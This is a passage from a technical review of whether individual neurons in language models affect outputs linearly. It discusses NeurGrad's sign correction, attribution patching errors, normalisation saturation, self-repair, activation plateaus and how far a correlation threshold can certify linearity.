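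NeurGrad corrects the direction by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation:

NeurGrad = gradient × sign(a), where sign(a) is 1 for a positive activation and −1 for a negative one.

A neuron with an activation of −0.1 and a gradient of 0.02 therefore gets an estimated NEG of −0.02. Zhao and colleagues arrived at the formula by noticing that the sign of the NEG depended on the signs of both the gradient and the activation, not by deriving it from theory.

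In BERT-base, the plain gradient differs from the NEG by 0.0061 on average, while NeurGrad differs from it by 0.000026. An estimate with the right size but the wrong sign is off by twice the true value, so the average NEG must be about 0.003 in size. NeurGrad's error is less than 1% of that. Apart from the sign, the slope over ±2 is almost exactly the gradient, which strongly supports the local explanation in BERT.

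The fitted slope can be close to the gradient even when the curve bends, because the shifts are symmetric around zero and the second-order term cancels out of the slope. In the earlier example with p = 0.3 and k = 1, the curve visibly bends, yet the gradient is 0.21 and the fitted slope is 0.187, a difference of only 11%.

The results for Llama 2 vary more. Llama2-7B has a NeurGrad correlation of 0.81, and NeurGrad's average error, 1.3 millionths, is slightly larger than the model's average gradient. Qwen2.5-7B, which also has the lowest share of linear curves, does worse, at 0.59. But in the earlier technical report, the correlation is 0.98 for Llama2-7B and only 0.78 for Llama2-70B, the reverse of the later results. If bends in the response curves caused the low correlations, the same models should have them in both versions of the study, so rounding error is a more likely cause.

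### What NeurGrad and integrated gradients cost

Measuring every NEG in Llama2-7B by intervention would take about 35 million runs for one prompt and one token. NeurGrad uses one forward pass and one backward pass to get the gradients of all neurons at once. Checking the signs of the activations adds almost no computation.

On one graphics card, Zhao and colleagues timed the plain gradient for Llama2-7B at 0.149 seconds, NeurGrad at 0.161 seconds and integrated gradients at 19.3 seconds. A Japanese paper by the same three researchers, *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025), reports that NeurGrad took 1.04 times as long as the plain gradient in both BERT-base and Llama2-7B. Integrated gradients took 26 times as long in BERT-base and 134 times as long in Llama2-7B, because it changes the activations and reruns the model several times for each layer. It also needed too much memory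 to run on Llama2-70B.

The comparison of accuracy is less fair because the two methods measure different quantities. Integrated gradients estimates the total change in probability as the activation goes from zero to its original value a, which equals a times the average gradient over that range. The NEG is the change in probability per unit of activation. If a neuron has a steep effect on the probability but an activation near zero, its NEG is large and its integrated gradients value is close to zero, and both are correct.

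This explains why integrated gradients estimates the NEG in BERT-base only about as well as guessing zero for every neuron would. Its average error is 0.0030, which is about the average size of the NEG. Most activations in BERT-base are so close to zero that integrated gradients gives values near zero too. Its low score isn't evidence that it is bad at dividing up credit for an answer, which is what it was designed to do.

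Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each method chooses neurons to change. For 1,000 prompts, they took the 1, 4 or 16 neurons that each method scored highest and shifted their activations by 0.1 to 1, upwards for positive neurons and downwards for negative ones. Shifting the neurons that NeurGrad selected raised the probability of the answer most. This test favours methods that measure slope per unit, since every neuron moves by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues add that integrated gradients is limited to positive neurons and so misses half of the candidates.

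### Why the sign of the activation should not matter

NeurGrad's correction is hard to reconcile with calculus. If an experimenter adds a small δ to an activation, the output changes by δ times the gradient, whether the activation is positive or negative. A straight response curve could slope in the opposite direction to its gradient only if it had a tiny reversed kink exactly at the original activation. Nearly every neuron in BERT would need such a kink, and nothing in the softmax, GELU or normalisation would create one.

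*About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, an undated thread on the forum of the neural network library PyTorch, discusses the same puzzle. A user called Xin reports that when they raised and lowered activations in a Llama-style model, the effect seemed to depend on the activation's sign. Another user, K. Frank, replied that these signs "play no special role" and suggested checking the gradient with smaller and smaller shifts, preferably in double precision, until the estimate settles, but stopping before rounding error becomes significant.

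There is one quantity for which NeurGrad is exactly right. The magnitude of an activation, |a|, grows when a positive activation rises and when a negative activation falls. The derivative of the probability with respect to this magnitude is

dp/d|a| = sign(a) × dp/da,

which is NeurGrad's formula. The experiments may therefore have shifted activations away from zero, by using a + δ × sign(a) where the description implies a + δ. A similar slip in recording the shifts would have the same result. Zhao and colleagues do not describe such a step, so this is an inference from their published numbers.

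The differences between models fit this explanation well. GELU returns a negative number for every negative input, and the mean activation in BERT-base is below zero, so most of its activations are almost certainly negative. Shifting away from zero would reverse the sign of the NEG for neurons with negative activations, so the correlation with the gradient should be strongly negative. Llama's gated neurons can have large activations of either sign. If about half are negative, the reversed and unreversed neurons should cancel out, and the correlation should be near zero. In the technical report, the three Llama 2 correlations are 0.01, −0.01 and −0.04.

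One can even read the balance of signs from the correlation. If gradients average about zero, the correlation between the gradient and sign(a) times the gradient is

Σ sign(a) × gradient² / Σ gradient².

A value of −0.89 means that neurons with positive activations account for only about 5.5% of the sum of squared gradients. Anyone with the model could check this figure without repeating any interventions.

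The results for integrated gradients support the same conclusion. The integrated gradients score is the activation times an average gradient, so it normally has the same sign as NeurGrad. This score correlates positively with the measured NEG in every model tested, including the three where the plain gradient correlates at around −0.9.

In BERT-base, the sizes of the fitted slopes match the size of the gradient almost perfectly. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the experimenters multiplied activations by a factor when they meant to add a constant. The slopes would then be proportional to the activation times the gradient, so their sizes would depend on how large each activation was.

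The NeurGrad formula in the technical report and in 趙 and colleagues has an extra minus sign, which the ACL 2025 paper drops. For a negative activation, the older formula returns the gradient unchanged. In BERT, where most activations are negative, it should therefore correlate with the NEG about as badly as the gradient does. The reported correlations of over 0.99 fit only the newer formula. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, and the line that applies the shift should show what the interventions did.

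### What the sign would change

If the shifts did go away from zero, the labels "positive" and "negative" would have to be redefined. A positive neuron would be one whose answer becomes more likely when its activation grows in magnitude. A negative activation grows in magnitude when it is lowered, so an engineer who followed the published definition and raised the activation would make the answer less likely. This would affect most neurons in BERT and perhaps half of those in Llama 2.

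Experiments that use the same convention throughout would still work. If the code that measures the NEG and the code that boosts selected neurons both move activations away from zero, NeurGrad will give the right direction every time, and the plain gradient will look worse than it is. That could be why NeurGrad outperformed the gradient so clearly in the selection test.

The even split between positive and negative neurons would be more interesting under the new definition, because an arbitrary choice of signs could explain an even split of ordinary slopes but not of NeurGrad's values. In a gated neuron, flipping the signs of u and v reverses both the activation and the gradient, so NeurGrad's value stays the same. A positive neuron with a straight response curve would be one that currently makes the answer more likely, since reducing its activation to zero would make the answer less likely.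 About half of the neurons would then be making the correct answer less likely, even on prompts that the model gets right.

None of this affects how straight the curves are. Reversing the shifts turns a response curve into its mirror image. Over a symmetric range, this leaves the absolute correlation and the size of the NEG unchanged, so the shares of linear neurons would not change.

### Attribution patching

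Many researchers rely on the same linear approximation without mentioning linear neurons. To find out which parts of a model matter for a task, they use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect as

gradient × (activation on the other prompt − original activation).

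Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the difference between the activations in the two forward passes as the shift δ, so its accuracy is a test of local linearity at activations that real text produces. The output is usually the difference between two logits, so any error must come from the layers before the softmax.

Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, warned about layer normalisation, which he called "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether normalisation was the main problem by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation and a version with ordinary fine-tuning. Attribution patching of the residual stream was about equally accurate in all three, so other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the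 error.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) report what they describe as the first systematic study of fast alternatives to activation patching. Attribution patching clearly outperformed the other methods they tested, but it also produced significant false negatives, giving low scores to components with large effects. This can happen when a component's direct and indirect routes have opposite effects, because their gradients may almost cancel at the original activation but not after a larger change. Kramár and colleagues modified the method to reduce these false negatives.

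*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyses the error with the same Taylor expansion. It divides the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. For a single neuron with probability as the output and a constant k, the score is the absolute value of (1 − 2p)kδ/2, the ratio derived above. A score far below 1 means the linear estimate is trustworthy. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the estimate can have the wrong sign.

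Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change in a component. In three model families, the curvature of this response was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the activation function produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. Only the downstream curvature can affect the experiments on linear neurons.

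Adding the second-order term takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Such a correction should work well if gradual bending explains most of the error, so the result supports the view that these models are smooth on the scale of a typical patch. It also shows that the first-order term alone can be inaccurate. However, their procedure screens attention heads, which usually have larger effects than single neurons.

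The approximation can fail completely when patching whole layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the effects estimated by attribution patching with the measured effects in models that control robots from images and instructions. For one model, π0.5, the two were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the measured effect was negative. Patching a whole layer can change the output much more than patching one neuron, so a local approximation should fail for whole layers first.

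In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested neurons more directly. They studied feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on three tasks: identifying which person a sentence refers to, completing facts, and making verbs agree with their subjects. They measured some effects exactly and compared them with the linear estimates.

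On a single prompt, many components had errors of the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured 256 neurons per layer, some of them as a representative sample, and used the median error of that sample to correct the estimates for all the neurons they hadn't measured. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. These percentages compare two ways of reducing the error, so they don't measure how large the error is relative to a typical neuron's effect.

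For one neuron, the second-order error is half the curvature times the square of the change in its activation. A square is never negative, so the error has the same sign as the curvature whether the activation rises or falls. If most errors have the same sign, the output must bend in the same direction for many neurons. This may be because of something the neurons share, such as a later normalisation step or a later layer.

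This is a problem for control because errors with the same sign add up when an engineer shifts many neurons together, whereas random errors would partly cancel. A bend too slight to see in each neuron's response curve could produce a substantial error over thousands of neurons, on top of any error from interactions between them.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In an example with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that the same components tended to have large errors on new prompts. A linear estimate can therefore be accurate for nearly all components and still miss much of what happens in the few that matter most.

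Researchers often use the gradient to shortlist neurons and then test the shortlist. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) ranks the gated neurons in two layers by attribution patching to find those involved in comparing numbers. Twelve neurons appeared in the top 20 for both versions of the task. To check the rankings, the researchers froze the top neurons on new examples and compared the effect with freezing randomly chosen ones. For a shortlist, the gradient only has to place roughly the right neurons near the top, which is much easier than predicting how far a probability will move.

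## The case that neuron effects are nonlinear where they are large

If response curves are straight only because each neuron has a small effect, they should bend for the few neurons with large effects, and for any neuron that an experimenter shifts far enough. These cases matter most for control, because someone who wants to change a model's answer will look for influential neurons and shift them enough to make a difference. A count of how many randomly chosen neurons act linearly could therefore be a poor guide to the results of such changes.

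### Curved responses in selected units

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched for small sets of units that make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. In one task, Llama 3.2 3B translated English words into French. For each unit, they took the difference between its average activation on prompts with ten examples and its average on prompts with none. They multiplied this difference by a gradient, as in attribution patching, to predict its effect on the logit of the correct French word.

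They then sampled units from the 16 with the highest predicted effect and shifted them one at a time, by different multiples of the difference. The logit of the correct word did not change linearly with the size of the shift. For some units it fell, although it was predicted to rise for all 16.

The comparison with Zhao and colleagues' experiments is indirect. These units are outputs of attention heads at the last token, not feed-forward neurons, and Ernst and colleagues plotted logits averaged over 100 prompts, not the probability for a single prompt. The bends are probably still relevant to neurons, because an attention unit in Llama also adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and its effect then passes through the same kinds of later steps. An average of straight lines is straight, so some of the curves for single prompts must bend. Because logits are computed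 before the softmax, the bends must come from earlier steps in the network.

The units that lowered the logit are weaker evidence of nonlinearity. To get more stable predictions, Ernst and colleagues used a modified gradient, with separate rules for activation functions, gated products and normalisation. This gradient is not the slope of the response curve, so a unit's curve could be straight and still fall where the modified gradient predicts a rise.

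They also shifted pairs of units from two different layers and found that the logit was highest when the two had different strengths. They describe this as an interaction, but two units with curved responses would each have their own best strength even if their effects simply added up. Showing an interaction would require finding that the best strength for one unit depends on the strength of the other.

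Accuracy on whole tasks gives some idea of how much the linear estimate misses. Ernst and colleagues compared two ways of choosing and shifting 64 units, which is fewer than 0.1% of all attention units. The simpler method picks the units with the largest linear estimates and multiplies all the shifts by one common factor. The full method starts from that result and recalculates the effects step by step, changing which units it shifts and how strongly it shifts each one. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital.

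| Model | No intervention | Linear estimate, one common factor | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1% | 72% | 86% |

The linear estimate accounts for most of the improvement, but refinement adds another 14 to 34 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from giving each unit its own strength, which could help even if the effects were linear.

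### Neurons that carry half of an answer

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied feed-forward neurons, so their experiment is closer to the one by Zhao and colleagues. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, with one true and the other false. They measured the output as the logit margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

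In each model, giving one or two neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the margin. In Llama-3-8B, this took only one neuron. If large effects were always nonlinear, these neurons should have strongly curved responses.

Ahmad and colleagues moved the activations from their original values to the partner's values, then continued in the same direction, up to four times the original difference. The table gives the change in the margin at each step for true statements.

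| Model | Neurons shifted | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | −2.07 | −2.27 | −2.48 | −2.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −5.26 | −5.07 | −3.56 | −2.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | −2.85 | −2.38 | −1.09 | −0.54 |

The steps in Llama grow by only 30% from first to last, even though the answer changes from right to wrong. So a neuron can have a very large effect and still have a nearly straight logit curve. In Qwen and Gemma, the second step is almost as large as the first, but the curve then flattens. By the end of step 1, the neurons have the activations that the opposite statement produces, so most of the flattening happens at activations that these statements don't normally produce.

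These results suggest that a large effect can still be linear, and that linearity depends more on how far activations are from normal than on the size of the effect. However, the results come from one task, and averaging over many statements could cancel out curves that bend in opposite directions.

### Saturation in the softmax and the normalisation

A logit that changes linearly can still produce a strongly curved probability. Suppose, rounding the Llama result, that the right answer starts with a logit margin of 4 over a single alternative and loses 2 at each step. Its probability goes from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The first step lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 38. At this scale, the softmax curvature calculated in the previous section is too large for a straight-line approximation. Any neuron that can reverse a confident answer must have a probability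 curve like this.

Normalisation causes saturation before the softmax. Let r be the residual stream and v a neuron's output vector, and suppose they are at right angles. Shifting the activation by t adds t times v to the stream. The size of this addition relative to the stream is

g = t |v| / |r|,

where the bars denote a vector's length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new stream is longer than the old one by a factor of √(1 + g²). Normalisation divides by the length, apart from a constant, which leaves

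part along v = g / √(1 + g²)

part along r = 1 / √(1 + g²).

| g | Part along v | Straight-line prediction | Part along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.32 |

At g = 0.1, the linear approximation is off by only 0.5%. At g = 1, the neuron's addition is as long as the whole stream, and the approximation overestimates its share by 41%. Tripling the addition to g = 3 raises its share only from 0.71 to 0.95, and no addition can raise it above 1. At g = 3, everything else in the stream shrinks to less than a third of its original size, so the later layers receive mostly the neuron's vector.

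In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, a preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Liu (2026) added single neurons' output vectors to the residual stream in six model architectures. Liu found that the part along v matched this formula to two decimal places. Liu also reports that one neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese and one in Llama-3.1-8B turns addition into multiplication, both once the part along v reaches about 0.3.

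A value of 0.3 corresponds to g = 0.31, where the straight line is off by only about 5%, so saturation in this normalisation can't explain why the language switches abruptly. Later layers might respond nonlinearly, but a sudden change in generated text is not evidence of a curved response. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the output changes suddenly when one logit overtakes another, even if all the logits move in straight lines.

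### Neurons that act through the normalisation scale

A few neurons act mainly by shrinking the rest of the stream, which is only a side effect for most neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examined last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that have unusually long output vectors but hardly change any logit directly. The final matrix turns the 768 numbers in the stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit, and these neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

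To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's prediction error over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the normalisation responding as usual and once with its divisor frozen at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor did not significantly change the effect. For six neurons of the special type, it changed the effect substantially, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it. Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B also contain neurons of this type.

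Such a neuron should have an unusual response curve. Suppose its output vector doesn't directly affect the logits and is at right angles to everything else in the stream, and the top token leads a single rival by 2 logits when the neuron's activation is zero. The lead at other activations is 2 / √(1 + g²), with g now measured from zero activation. The top token's probability is 88% at g = 0, 80% at g = 1 and 65% at g = 3. Negative values of g give the same probabilities, so the curve is a hump centered on zero. Near the top of the hump, a shift in either direction lowers the probability. At large activations, a small shift in one direction raises the probability and a shift in the other lowers it, much as with an ordinary neuron.

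The experiment dates from 2024, and later work suggests that normalisation plays a smaller part elsewhere. Attribution patching was about as accurate in GPT-2 Small without normalisation as with it (see the previous section). Ahmad and colleagues found that when the main true-or-false neurons were shifted, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in later neurons' contributions.

### Later neurons and attention patterns

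On the indirect route, a shift can bend the response curve by switching later neurons on or off. A later neuron switches when the shift moves its GELU or SiLU input between the flat range well below zero and the nearly straight range above zero.

In Llama's gated neurons, the second input adds another source of curvature. Suppose a shift δ changes both inputs in proportion and the gate is already open, so that its output is close to its input. The later neuron's activation is then roughly

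(p + αδ) × (q + βδ) = pq + (pβ + qα)δ + αβδ²,

where p and q are the original inputs and α and β are their rates of change. The last term is a curve even though no neuron has switched on or off.

When a single neuron in a later layer switches on or off, the output usually changes too little to notice. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that moved the residual stream gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output typically changed abruptly only once, even though hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. Many small bends at different points along the path seem to merge into a fairly smooth curve, which helps explain why ordinary response curves are so straight.

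Attention can produce larger bends because it uses its own softmax to divide its weight between positions in the text. Matthew Shinkle points out in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* that the weight on a position is close to 0 when its score is far below the others and close to 1 when it is far above them. With two positions, a score 5 below the other gives a weight of 0.7%, an equal score gives 50%, and a score 5 above gives 99.3%. A neuron that steadily raises one score would therefore barely change the weight at first, then change it rapidly, then barely change it again.

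Neurons in Llama's last feed-forward block affect the output at the answer position only through the direct route, so only the final normalisation and the softmax can make their effects nonlinear. Neurons in early layers are subject to every source of nonlinearity in the network.

### Self-repair

Later layers can also partly undo a change, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the logit of the most likely token.

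Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change expected from the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output made the correct token more likely.

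Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the logits. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

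Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct contribution falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half the loss. Most of the remaining self-repair must come from layers that respond to the missing output, including small groups of feed-forward neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

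Self-repair, in which later layers cancel part of a change, is often cited as a reason why interventions have unpredictable effects. It bends a response curve only if the cancelled share depends on the size of the change. If later layers always cancel 60% of a change, the curve is as straight as it would be without self-repair, but with 40% of the slope.

Most self-repair experiments cannot detect such a dependence because they compare only two conditions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, an attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes 0.07 to the logit difference between the right and wrong name in a sentence. When the heads that normally supply the right name are removed, its contribution rises to 0.21. These two measurements fit both a backup that switches on after a failure and a head that responds in proportion to what the other heads write.

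Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, even without any intervention. They then varied the strength of one layer's contribution. As it rose from zero to twice its normal value, the next layer's opposition, measured by the angle between the two contributions, grew almost linearly. Beyond twice the normal strength, the opposition began to weaken. A response curve should therefore become steeper there rather than flatter, because each further increase would meet less resistance.

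Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for single neurons and other small units. Across their four models, they shifted the main neurons and measured how 81 later units' contributions to the true-or-false answer changed. For 68 of these units, the contribution had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were in the direction that compensates for the shift. Straight lines fitted at three activation values predicted the contributions at two other values within the normal range, with a median error of 9% of each unit's full range. The compensation therefore also occurs in the unmodified model, with a roughly constant coefficient.

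Outside the normal range, the compensation levels off. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that compensation explains why the margin in Gemma and Qwen falls by less with each step, but their example neuron in Gemma doesn't fit this explanation well. On true statements, its contribution rises by 1.89 in the first step but only by 0.59, 0.12 and 0.04 in the next three. Because this compensation grows by less each time, the margin should fall faster in the later steps. They also report that the residual stream gets longer as the curves flatten, so saturation in the normalisation may be a better explanation for Gemma, perhaps along with other later units.

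### Plateaus and sudden changes

The clearest examples of nonlinearity come from experiments that perturb the whole residual stream. In their 2024 *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel changed the stream early in GPT-2 Small by increasing amounts and measured how much the output changed. This and related work found activation plateaus, where the output barely responds to small changes but shifts abruptly once they are large enough.

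KL divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exaggerates this pattern. It is zero without a perturbation and can never be negative, so its curve starts flat. For small perturbations, it grows with the square of the perturbation's size, even if every logit responds linearly. The distance between two vectors inside the model doesn't have this problem, because in a linear network it would grow in proportion to the perturbation, however small.

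There is good evidence that plateaus are real. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that they occur around activations the model produces from text but not around random points with similar statistics. If the measure alone caused the flat start, it would appear around both. The *Stable regions* experiments found no plateaus in untrained models. In *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their preliminary results suggest that the transitions become more abrupt as models use more computation. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' view that larger models are more linear, because each neuron in a larger model is a smaller part of the stream and so is less likely to push it off a plateau.

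Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the edges of plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the stream moved near the end of the network. They define a plateau's edge as the angle at which this distance reaches a threshold, normally half the largest distance that both directions in a pair can produce.

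Some of their directions corresponded to concepts. They obtained the direction for gender, for instance, by averaging the differences between pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared each direction with mixtures of two, using the formula

(x / x₁)^p + (y / y₂)^p = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the edge, and x₁ and y₂ are the amounts needed when using each direction alone. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push.

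The value of p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that models correct errors by suppressing small disturbances that don't resemble a meaningful concept. But the difference is modest. With p = 2.3, an even mixture only has to be about 5% larger than a single direction to reach the edge.

None of these experiments shifted a single neuron, but they show how a neuron could pass a test of linearity within ±2 and still behave very differently outside that range. By the geometry above, a neuron with g = 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees. If that is well inside the plateau, the measured curve will be nearly flat and possibly straight. Extending that line to a much larger shift would then miss the abrupt change at the plateau's edge. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation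 and the measurement, so this error is more likely for neurons in early layers.

### Selected units and large shifts

Supporters of the linear view can reply that all this evidence comes from selected units or large shifts. Ernst and colleagues chose 16 units for their predicted effect, the entropy experiment studied six unusual neurons, and the plateau experiments shifted the entire residual stream. None of these conditions applies to most neurons shifted by up to 2. In Llama3.2-3B, where Ernst and colleagues found curved responses, almost 95% of Zhao and colleagues' curves for random neurons passed the linearity test.

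In Llama2-7B, the similar share for neurons with the largest gradients is weak evidence that influential neurons are linear, because the test hardly covered neurons with large effects on the probability. Even if 100 neurons accounted for the model's whole gradient sum of 0.36, each would change the probability by an average of just 0.0036 per unit of activation. BERT-base is a better test because some of its neurons have gradients above 0.1. About 96% of its large-gradient curves passed.

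The reply successfully defends the claim about most neurons, but it is less helpful for control, because the exceptions may be the neurons an engineer would want to use. In BERT-base, 92% of the curves for random neurons pass, which leaves about 2,900 neurons per prompt that don't. By comparison, Ernst and colleagues needed at most 64 units to make a model perform most of their tasks.

But the claim that influential neurons are generally nonlinear is also too strong. The Llama neuron that carries half of a true-or-false answer has a nearly straight logit curve, even far beyond its normal range. A single slope would predict its effect on the logits quite well, though predicting the probability would still require applying the softmax.

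## What a correlation coefficient can and cannot show about linearity

Nearly all the evidence that neurons act linearly relies on one statistic, the Pearson correlation between activation shifts and output shifts. Zhao and colleagues count a response curve as linear if this correlation is at least 0.95 for shifts within ±2, and most curves pass. How much this supports the general claim depends on which nonlinear curves would also pass and why some curves fail.

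### What r measures

For a set of activation shifts δ and output shifts Δ, with means δ̄ and Δ̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(δ − δ̄)(Δ − Δ̄) / √(Σ(δ − δ̄)² × Σ(Δ − Δ̄)²).

The correlation coefficient, r, equals 1 or −1 only when every point lies exactly on a sloping line. Its square is the share of the variation in the output shifts that the best straight line accounts for. At r = 0.95 that share is 90%, and the points typically lie about 31% as far from the line as from their mean. At r = 0.99 the share is 98% and the typical distance is 14%.

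r² measures how much better a sloping line fits the data than a flat one. Lemyre, Chalifoux and colleagues (2022), discussing the use of r and r² in forensic toxicology, note that a high value means that the sloping line explains the data better than no model at all. Any curve that climbs steadily is much closer to a sloping line than to a flat one, so it has a high r. But r does not measure whether a bent line would fit better still.

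Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient in 1896. Asuero, in an overview of its uses, describes it as a measure of how strongly two quantities are related when both vary at random. In an intervention experiment, the researcher chooses the activation shifts, and there is usually no doubt that the output depends on them. The open question is the shape of that dependence, which the coefficient was not designed to measure.

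In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets that have the same fitted line and the same correlation, 0.82, but look different when plotted. The first is an ordinary scatter around a line, the second is a smooth arch, the third is a perfect line with one stray point, and in the fourth a single point determines the slope.

The correlation can be zero even when the effect is regular. If the output is the square of the shift and the shifts run from −1 to 1, the fall on one side cancels the rise on the other. Neurons that act mainly through the normalisation scale can have hump-shaped curves, which cancel in the same way, so a neuron with a low r may still have an effect.

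### Curved responses with a high r

The correlation of a known curve is easy to work out. Take y = x² for very many evenly spaced values of x from 0 to 1. The variance of x is 1/12, the variance of x² is 4/45, and the covariance of the two is 1/12, so

r = (1/12) / √(1/12 × 4/45) = 0.968.

This curve starts flat and ends with a slope of 2, yet it passes the 0.95 threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other shapes. The first column of results uses 21 evenly spaced points, the same number that Zhao and colleagues' grid has between −2 and 2.

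| Curve | r, 21 points | r, very many points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x from −2 to 2 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Exponential curve that rises 7.4-fold | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Square, x² for x from 0 to 1 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Logistic curve that rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| Sudden step in the middle, flat on both sides | 0.886 | 0.866 |

The gentler logistic curve raises a probability from 12% to 88%. Its slope falls by more than half, from 0.25 in the middle to 0.105 at the ends, but the curve still passes a correlation threshold of 0.99.

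The steeper logistic curve is a more serious problem. It describes a neuron that switches an answer almost completely from off to on. Most of the change happens in the middle third of the range, and the neuron has hardly any effect near either end. Few people would call this response linear, but it passes at 0.95. The sudden step is the only one of the five shapes that fails.

### How much bend each threshold allows

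Suppose a response curve has only a linear and a quadratic term, Δ = bδ + cδ². Write L for the largest shift and q = cL/b for the size of the quadratic term relative to the linear one at the end of the range. The two terms are uncorrelated when the shifts are symmetric around zero, so for 21 points

r² = 1 / (1 + 0.291 q²).

Solving for q gives the largest bend that each threshold permits.

| Threshold | Largest q | Upward change ÷ downward change | Slope at the two ends, relative to the middle |
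|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 4.1 | 2.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

At the lower threshold, a shift of 2 in one direction can have four times the effect of a shift of 2 in the other. The slope can also change sign before the end of the range, so decreasing the activation further raises the probability again. A threshold of 0.99 rules out such reversals for curves of this kind, but the slope can still triple from one end of the range to the other.

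Exponential growth can also produce a high r. With 21 points, an exponential curve can rise about twelvefold over the range before r drops below 0.95, and about threefold before it drops below 0.99.

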